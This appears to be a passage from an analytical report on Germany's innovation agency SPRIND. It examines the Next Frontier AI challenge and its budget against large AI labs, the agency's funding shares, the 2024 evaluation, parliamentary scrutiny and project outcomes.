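For SPRIND, 125 million euros is equal to more than half of its entire 2024 budget. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic invest billions in their models, according to SPRIND's web page for the Challenge, *Next Frontier AI*. The 26.5 million euros that a winner can receive is a fraction of what Anthropic or the French company Mistral has raised, according to The Next Web. SPRIND noted that Ineffable Intelligence, a young London company, raised 1.1 billion dollars in an early funding round. That is several times the budget for all ten teams.

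SPRIND accepts that it cannot win such a contest. It argues that a European team that copies today's leading labs will lose on cost and speed, and Costard says that anyone who copies what those labs did five years ago will end up five years behind. SPRIND bases its hopes on timing instead. A new technology often improves slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off, in an S-shaped curve. SPRIND expects a different kind of AI to start a new curve, and argues that early entry and expertise count for more than capital at that stage.

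The second half of this argument is much weaker than the first. The 125 million euros would buy only a poor imitation of existing models, but a new approach may not stay cheap. SPRIND itself assumes that each winner will need a billion euros once its idea works. The large labs can also search for new designs, with more researchers and far more computing power, and they can adopt a good one that somebody else publishes. SPRIND seems aware of this danger, since from the second stage it expects teams to have "technical secrets" that give them an advantage.

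Ballesteros and her co-authors take a view close to SPRIND's and cite Next Frontier AI as an example of the research Europe needs. They argue that new technologies offer real but brief openings, and that Europe wastes money when it tries to catch up in technologies that are no longer at the frontier. To show that limited means can lead to invention, they point to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built a competitive model with restricted access to chips. But DeepSeek did so by training transformers more efficiently, which makes it a poor example of a leap to a new kind of AI, even though it shows that a smaller effort can succeed. SPRIND's rules exclude teams that offer only modest gains in efficiency.

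Time may be as scarce as money. Allison Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute and sits on the jury, told SPRIND that Europe has "a window of two or three years". If she is right, the winners will start looking for their billion just as that window closes. Another juror, the AI researcher Andreas Köpf, expects AI systems to speed up their own development. That would favour the companies that already have the strongest systems. Both jurors made these remarks in SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* (2026) while explaining why they support the programme, not as objections to it.

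The winners would also need money to expand, which Laguna says German start-ups struggle to find. Recent deals offer some hope. Besides Ineffable, AMI Labs in Paris raised more than a billion dollars in the months before SPRIND chose its teams, and Recursive Superintelligence in London raised 650 million. Otterbach took this as proof that Europe can finance AI on a large scale, but said Europe needed thirty such companies, majority-owned by Europeans.

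The same deals raise the question of why the state should pay at all when investors already give a billion dollars to companies at such an early stage. According to The Next Web, SPRIND argues that researchers with a promising idea often lack the computing power, legal help and business experience to turn it into a company. This is plausible for unknown founders, but less so for people who have already worked at the leading labs.

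European ownership is harder to secure. A team must have its headquarters in the EU, Britain, Israel, Switzerland or another country of the European Free Trade Association. But SPRIND receives no shares for its prize money, so it has no vote on a later sale. The Next Web notes that American companies bought some of Europe's most important AI firms, such as London's DeepMind and Finland's Silo AI. It calls the Challenge the most serious attempt yet by a European government to create frontier labs, but describes the budget as "modest by frontier lab standards".

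A European lab could still depend on foreign chips. On 19 October 2026 the German government announced an AI partnership with Nvidia, the American chip maker, reportedly involving several hundred million euros to bring its chips to Germany. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) considered the partnership sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software. They thought Europe had its best chance of catching up in specific applications of AI. Some of SPRIND's teams, particularly those working on robots and industrial measurements, fit that advice reasonably well, but the aim of creating three general competitors to the American labs does not.

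Ballesteros and colleagues suggest that public funders could test for such dependence by requiring teams to show how their systems would work if they lost access to a foreign model, a chip supplier or a source of computing power. Next Frontier AI's milestones include no such test. They require long-term access to computing power, but a team could meet that requirement with a contract for American chips.

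### Where SPRIND's money had gone by April 2026

SPRIND's commitments up to the spring of 2026 give a different picture from its publicity about AI. The government told parliament how the agency's contractually committed funding was divided in April of that year. Deutscher Bundestag gives these shares, among others:

| Field or competition | Share of committed funding |
|---|---|
| Energy | 25.98% |
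| Medicine | 24.38% |
| Chemistry and biology | 7.96% |
| IT hardware | 5.80% |
| IT software | 4.32% |
| Deepfake Detection & Prevention | 0.78% |
| Composite Learning | 0.62% |
| New computing concepts | 0.37% |
| Next Frontier AI Concepts 1 | 0.12% |

Energy and medicine together accounted for half the money, about five times as much as IT hardware and software. The bottom four competitions in the table accounted for less than 2 percent combined.

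These figures do not show how much SPRIND spends on AI. The AfD parliamentary group asked for the share of digital and AI projects, but SPRIND sorts its projects by industry and has no category for AI. A program that searches for new drugs may count as medicine, and a new chip may have nothing to do with AI.

The count was also made before the main Challenge, whose teams started in July. The 0.12 percent probably belongs to one of two small preliminary competitions that SPRIND held for early applicants at the beginning of 2026, which Mörsch describes in *SPRIND*. The Challenge will change the proportions considerably, since the full 125 million euros would equal almost a third of the 401 million that SPRIND reported as investments at the end of 2025, apparently the total since its founding.

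## How evaluators, parliament and outside observers have judged the agency under Laguna

### Early doubts, 2018 to 2021

The Federal Court of Audit raised its doubts in October 2018, nine months before Laguna's appointment. It wanted companies in principle to repay public money for research close to application, but almost none has been repaid so far. The government told the AfD in the Bundestag that SPRIND had earned about 250,000 euros of its own since 2019, all from a University of Chicago competition in 2025.

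That does not settle whether the auditors were right, because most of the loans to subsidiaries date from 2021 or later and run for up to five years. The 2024 evaluators thought the repayment terms themselves made a successful sale far less likely, because state-aid law requires inventors who want their technology back to pay several times the original loan.

By 2021 the complaint had reversed, and prominent critics said the government was controlling SPRIND too tightly. At a research summit, Chancellor Angela Merkel had criticised the restrictions. In October 2021, Ronzheimer (2021) interviewed Laguna and EFI chair Uwe Cantner together in *Top oder Flop?*, for the engineering magazine VDE Dialog, and asked them what should follow from her remarks.

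Cantner summed up Merkel's view as being that bureaucratic and political fetters kept the agency from getting going. He agreed with her. The ministries, he said, treated SPRIND like one of their ordinary funding programmes, although no ministry tells a Max Planck or Fraunhofer institute how to run its research. Laguna said that officials do their job by preventing failure, but that an agency which did the same would fail at its own job of taking risks. His example was a subsidiary developing an analogue computer. Public-sector pay made it hard to hire the best chip designers, and procurement law forced the company to invite bids from all over Europe for anything dearer than a ballpoint pen. (The last part was an exaggeration, since EU law requires such tenders only for larger contracts.)

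Laguna also reported, in an interim account, that SPRIND had received more than 650 submissions, validated about 20 projects and chosen four for large-scale funding. About 80 percent of the ideas came from lone inventors and others outside research institutions, whom he thought the innovation system had missed. The figure shows that SPRIND reached such people, but he did not say how many of the validated projects were theirs.

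Cantner and Laguna hardly differed on freedom for the agency, but they disagreed more about industrial policy. Cantner wanted Germany to enter niches where Asian and American competitors were not yet active, such as quantum and analogue computing. Laguna also wanted a factory for the most advanced chips, and thought working towards one was part of SPRIND's task. The agency's planned budget of a billion euros over ten years would not have paid for such a factory, so he could only argue for it.

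They also had different ideas about government. Cantner thought politicians could hand the execution of a policy to an agency, but he had reservations about handing over the political decision itself. He proposed a digital ministry with the power to coordinate the others. Laguna preferred an "innovation or transformation ministry" with a small, strong team that would take up one subject after another.

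### How the 2024 evaluation was done

The research ministry commissioned the first full evaluation of SPRIND, which ran from August 2023 to December 2024. Berghäuser, Stolz and colleagues published a summary in January 2025 (*Evaluation der SPRIND GmbH*). The full text became public only in June 2026, when the government attached it to its answer to the AfD.

The evaluators interviewed managers, employees, board members, outside experts and inventors, including some who had turned SPRIND down. They studied its internal documents and counted its media appearances. They also ran two online surveys in 2024. In the first, 56 of the 83 invited Challenge participants gave usable answers. About three quarters of the 83 employees below the two managing directors took part in the second.

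The evaluators' contract did not include judging individual projects, so they could say whether SPRIND was well equipped to find breakthrough innovations, but they did not examine whether it had found any. Hendrik Berghäuser of Fraunhofer ISI later said it was too early to judge that, because such technologies take a very long time to show their potential.

Fraunhofer ISI worked on the evaluation and was also SPRIND's partner in IP-Transfer 3.0, a pilot programme on how research institutions pass patents to new companies. The evaluators mentioned the programme but did not assess it. They bluntly rejected the subsidiary model, which suggests that the connection did not make them reluctant to criticise.

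### Praise for speed and for the Challenges

SPRIND had become faster at handling ideas. In 2020 and 2021, a submission took an average of 4.5 months to reach the final committee, and a successful team waited another 4.25 months for its contract. In 2022 and 2023, the two stages took 2.2 and 3.4 months, reducing the total wait by about a third to 5.6 months.

The Challenges are much quicker. SPRIND usually makes its first selection within three weeks of the deadline, and successful teams have a signed agreement a few days after presenting to the jury. Of the participants surveyed, 96 percent rated the length of the selection process as good or fairly good, and just as many thought a Challenge was a suitable way to fund breakthrough innovation. Start-ups liked being able to spend the money as they saw fit. Some universities were less happy because their legal departments did not know the type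 of contract and delayed it with questions.

Participants were more critical of the juries. Only about 62 percent rated the transparency of the selection as good or fairly good. The lowest marks came from the first Challenge, on antiviral drugs, whose participants rated the jury's composition and feedback three out of five on average. SPRIND had put that jury together during the pandemic, when many of the right experts were busy. Later Challenges scored better, which the evaluators took as a sign that the agency had learned. However, the groups of respondents were very small and included teams that had already lost.

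More than 70 percent of respondents said that their technology had matured through the Challenge, and about half said that they had become more attractive to investors. Fewer than 40 percent reported new partners or customers. The evaluators suspected that the answers were too favourable, and many respondents were still receiving or hoping for SPRIND's money. Even so, 28 percent called the goal of their Challenge unrealistic. The evaluators thought that an agency for breakthroughs should set goals that many teams will miss, but they advised SPRIND to keep the targets for each stage achievable.

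They also warned that speed and quality could suffer as submissions increased, especially in fields where SPRIND lacked its own experts. Interviewees said it still lacked suitable expertise in artificial intelligence, a year before it announced Next Frontier AI. The concern about speed soon looked justified. Submissions rose from 447 in 2024 to 686 in 2025, and the share of planned reviews that SPRIND completed fell from 78 to 63.8 percent.

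### Independence and the risk of drift

SPRIND accepts ideas from every field, and the evaluators thought this was right for a country with such varied industries. But an agency without fixed subjects has difficulty explaining why a request falls outside its remit. Politicians can bring it their own projects, and a new government can bring new priorities. The evaluators therefore considered it essential that SPRIND alone decide what to fund, and that it refuse work that does not fit its mission and that other organisations could do.

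They had in mind "Mein Bildungsraum", a digital education platform that SPRIND had taken on for the government and assigned twelve posts to. Ministries had also begun to commission Challenges. These commissions threaten SPRIND's independence less than a platform that needs permanent staff, because SPRIND may decline them and designs the competitions itself.

The two warnings are slightly at odds, because if SPRIND is free to choose its work, it is also free to accept a ministry's well-paid side project. Formal independence will then do little to prevent drift, and much depends on whether its managers refuse such projects. The evaluators did not say who decided to accept the education platform, so they give no grounds for blaming Laguna in particular.

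### Staff, leadership and publicity

In the staff survey, 87 percent were satisfied with their jobs and 8 percent were rather dissatisfied. The published summary describes the 87 percent as "(very) satisfied", but the full text uses the weaker "(rather) satisfied". More than 90 percent said they could raise problems and criticism openly. Employees were less content with feedback: 55 percent said they received constructive feedback, and only a third said anyone discussed their career prospects with them. More than 30 percent of women were dissatisfied with how well they could combine work and family, compared with just under 15 percent of men, though each group had only about 30 members.

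The evaluators rated the organisation's leadership and personnel management as "adäquat" ("appropriate") overall. The German word is more favourable than the English "adequate", but it is still restrained praise. The rating covers both managing directors.

The evaluators came closest to judging Laguna himself in their advice on publicity. They wrote that SPRIND had become considerably better known thanks to the presence of its "scientific management", the side of the agency that he heads, but they did not name him. In the staff survey, about 65 percent of employees said that the people in charge had been an important reason for applying, and scientific staff mentioned the management more often than administrative staff did.

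In a 2022 poll that SPRIND commissioned from the research company Civey, about half the decision-makers in politics, business and science had heard of the agency, compared with between 5 and 9 percent of researchers and founders, whose ideas it needs. SPRIND was then two and a half years old, and media coverage has grown a good deal since. The evaluators considered its publicity spending reasonable, at about 0.3 percent of the total budget, but suggested that it leave events for the general public, such as science slams, to others and concentrate on potential inventors. They also wanted SPRIND to do more to reach women, who had sent in only about a tenth of the project ideas.

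### Reactions in 2025

SPRIND (2025) announced the evaluation results on 28 January with a list of five key findings, all favourable. The list covers the agency's unique role, its openness to all subjects and its entrepreneurial culture. It omits the verdict on the subsidiaries and the warnings about independence and drift, which readers could find only in the evaluators' summary.

Two evaluators voiced concerns in *Germany's Sprind innovation agency* (2025), published by Science|Business, a news service on European research policy. Florian Berger of Technopolis praised the agency's culture as very different from that of other German funders, but he feared that work such as the education platform would lead the government to see SPRIND as just another project manager. Berghäuser said that the ministry had so far left the agency alone, but that the next government might take a different view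 of supervision.

He also worried about what happens after SPRIND's money runs out. A young company can raise 10 or 20 million euros in Germany without much trouble, he said, but the technologies SPRIND looks for need several hundred million in the next round. Few investors in Europe offer that much, so a successful company might leave. Laguna makes the same complaint about German finance, but the evaluator doubted that SPRIND could do much about it.

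Politicians from rival parties supported the agency before the February 2025 election. Thomas Jarzombek, the Christian Democrats' spokesman on research, called it "our baby", and the Greens praised its competitions in their manifesto. These comments were about the agency rather than Laguna himself. The strongest endorsement of him was still Michael Bruno Klein's proposal, at the 2023 hearing, to give him ten years of complete freedom.

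The Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof) returned to the research ministry's finances on 24 September 2025. *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025) mentions SPRIND in a footnote, as one of the responsibilities the ministry was taking over from the economics ministry. The auditors were more broadly concerned with parliament's control over spending. The draft budget for 2026 gave the ministry 21.3 billion euros, 1.1 billion less than the year before. That figure already assumed savings of 431 million, and the ministry could largely choose where to make them. The auditors said that this left too many decisions to the ministry. They also pointed out that the ministry spares money which research institutes manage themselves, so the cuts fall on other programmes. The Freedom Act allows SPRIND to manage part of its own budget in a similar way. The auditors did not apply the argument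 to SPRIND, but they may dislike such freedoms for this reason even where an agency uses them well.

### What became of the projects

The AfD parliamentary group asked the government 37 questions about what taxpayers had received for their money. The questions covered the agency's costs, sales and projects, including whether some of the funding was "ideologically driven". The government replied on 17 June 2026.

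SPRIND had funded 314 projects by the end of April. It stopped funding 172 of them, or 55 percent, after its review found that the innovation could not realise its disruptive potential. That share does not necessarily indicate failure, because a negative answer from a validation contract can avoid the need for a loan of many millions, and Challenges are designed to drop teams. The government did not say how many of the 172 came from each kind of funding, or how much they had cost.

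The other 142 projects are not proven successes either. Some are still running, and SPRIND also stops funding a promising project when private investors are willing to pay. Outside the competitions, it had broken off funding early for only three projects, ARX Landsysteme, EMROD and Future Drive, over missed milestones and unmet contractual obligations. All three continued without SPRIND. By the end of 2025, the agency had never reclaimed money from anyone.

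The government relied on SPRIND's first survey of its teams, in December 2025, for information about sales. Of 235 teams, 162 replied, and 81 of these said they had earned revenue. Those 81 teams reported a total of about 71 million euros for 2025, an average of just under 900,000 euros each.

Such a survey leaves several things open:

- If none of the 73 silent teams had any revenue, the true share would be about a third. If all of them did, it would be about two thirds.
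- One or two larger companies may account for most of the 71 million. The average would then describe hardly any team.
- A team may have earned the money from consulting or an older product, and not from the technology that SPRIND paid for.
- Revenue is not profit, and a single year does not show growth.

Above all, the survey cannot show what would have happened without SPRIND. This also limits what can be concluded from the teams' reports of about 2.8 euros in private capital for every euro of public money. For example, SPRIND supported Reverion, a Munich company that builds highly efficient power plants, with 3 million euros in the energy storage Challenge. In September 2024, Reverion raised 62 million dollars from investors and public funders. SPRIND had considered joining in but withdrew because so many others were interested. Its early money may have persuaded them, or they may have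 wanted to invest anyway, and the amount raised does not show which.

The factor of 2.8 is far below the 20 that Laguna had told parliament would be a success after ten years. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since barely six years had passed and the subsidiaries could not take private investors. But the figure is no evidence that SPRIND is close to his goal.

### The 3 percent target

SPRIND reports to its supervisory board and its owner every quarter on four targets:

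| Measure | Target | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New submissions | 100 | 224 | 297 |
| Planned reviews completed | 80% | 63.8% | 30.9% |
| Submissions with breakthrough potential | 3% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| Contracts signed with projects selected as promising | 80% | 64.2% | 44.2% |

All four targets measure the agency's activity, not its effect on the economy. The evaluators had already objected that the number of submissions depends partly on things SPRIND does not control, and that the share it selects does not show whether it chose well. They were particularly uneasy about the third target. If SPRIND must find breakthrough potential in 3 percent of the ideas it examines, its staff may be tempted to overrate doubtful ones to reach that figure.

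A year later the reported rate had jumped from 4.4 percent for 2024 to 16.7 percent. It had been 6.8 percent in 2021, 9.4 percent in 2022 and 7.4 percent in 2023. SPRIND had exceeded the target every year, so its staff had no need to be generous to meet it, even though the jump looks like what had been feared.

There are other possible explanations for the jump. Employees had told the evaluators that submissions were getting better, and the Freedom Act had given good companies a new reason to apply. The jump may also compare three months with a full year, because the government gives 16.7 percent both for the last quarter of 2025 and in its table of yearly figures. The government also cautioned that SPRIND had changed its reporting over time and that the figures may not be fully comparable.

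None of this rules out generous labelling by SPRIND, which awards the label itself. The government declined to say where it saw disruptive potential in the projects from the Challenges, on the grounds that this judgment belongs to SPRIND, with the involvement of its board. The low share of signed contracts could mean that some promising ideas seemed weaker on a second look, or that the paperwork was late. A fair test would be to give outside experts a mixed sample of ideas from 2024 and 2025, without dates or SPRIND's verdicts, and see whether they also found more promise in the later ones.

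### The demand for a return on investment

The AfD group also asked what SPRIND's return on investment was over the whole funding period, or why nobody had calculated it. The government gave no figure. It said that breakthrough innovation requires a willingness to take risks, so it had decided not to measure success by financial methods alone. It argued that methods such as net present value, which converts expected future income into today's money, mainly capture short-term effects and would underestimate benefits that often appear only after many years.

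This is a weak argument for a defensible position. Net present value can include income from the distant future, but nobody can predict that income for a technology still in the laboratory, and most of SPRIND's projects are at an early stage. A figure calculated now would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it. The evaluators gave a better reason for caution, which is that SPRIND's contribution becomes very hard to separate from everyone else's after several years. They also doubted that a low financial return would necessarily count as failure, since SPRIND does not aim for profit.

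The questioners still had a point, because objecting to the use of financial figures alone does not justify publishing none, and parliament has to decide every year how much SPRIND should receive. When they asked for estimates of the wider economic benefit, the government replied that research on innovation left no doubt about the funding approach. That research may support having such an agency, but it cannot show whether SPRIND is doing well. The government also withheld unpublished figures on individual companies as business secrets, so members of parliament could not check the 71 million euros company by company.

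The evaluators recommended adding case histories that follow an innovation from first idea to use. These could show how SPRIND's money mattered in a particular case, provided someone also writes up the failures. The figures should also improve, because contracts signed since the beginning of 2026 require teams to report their sales after the funding ends, which many older contracts did not, and because SPRIND planned a much larger survey for December of that year.
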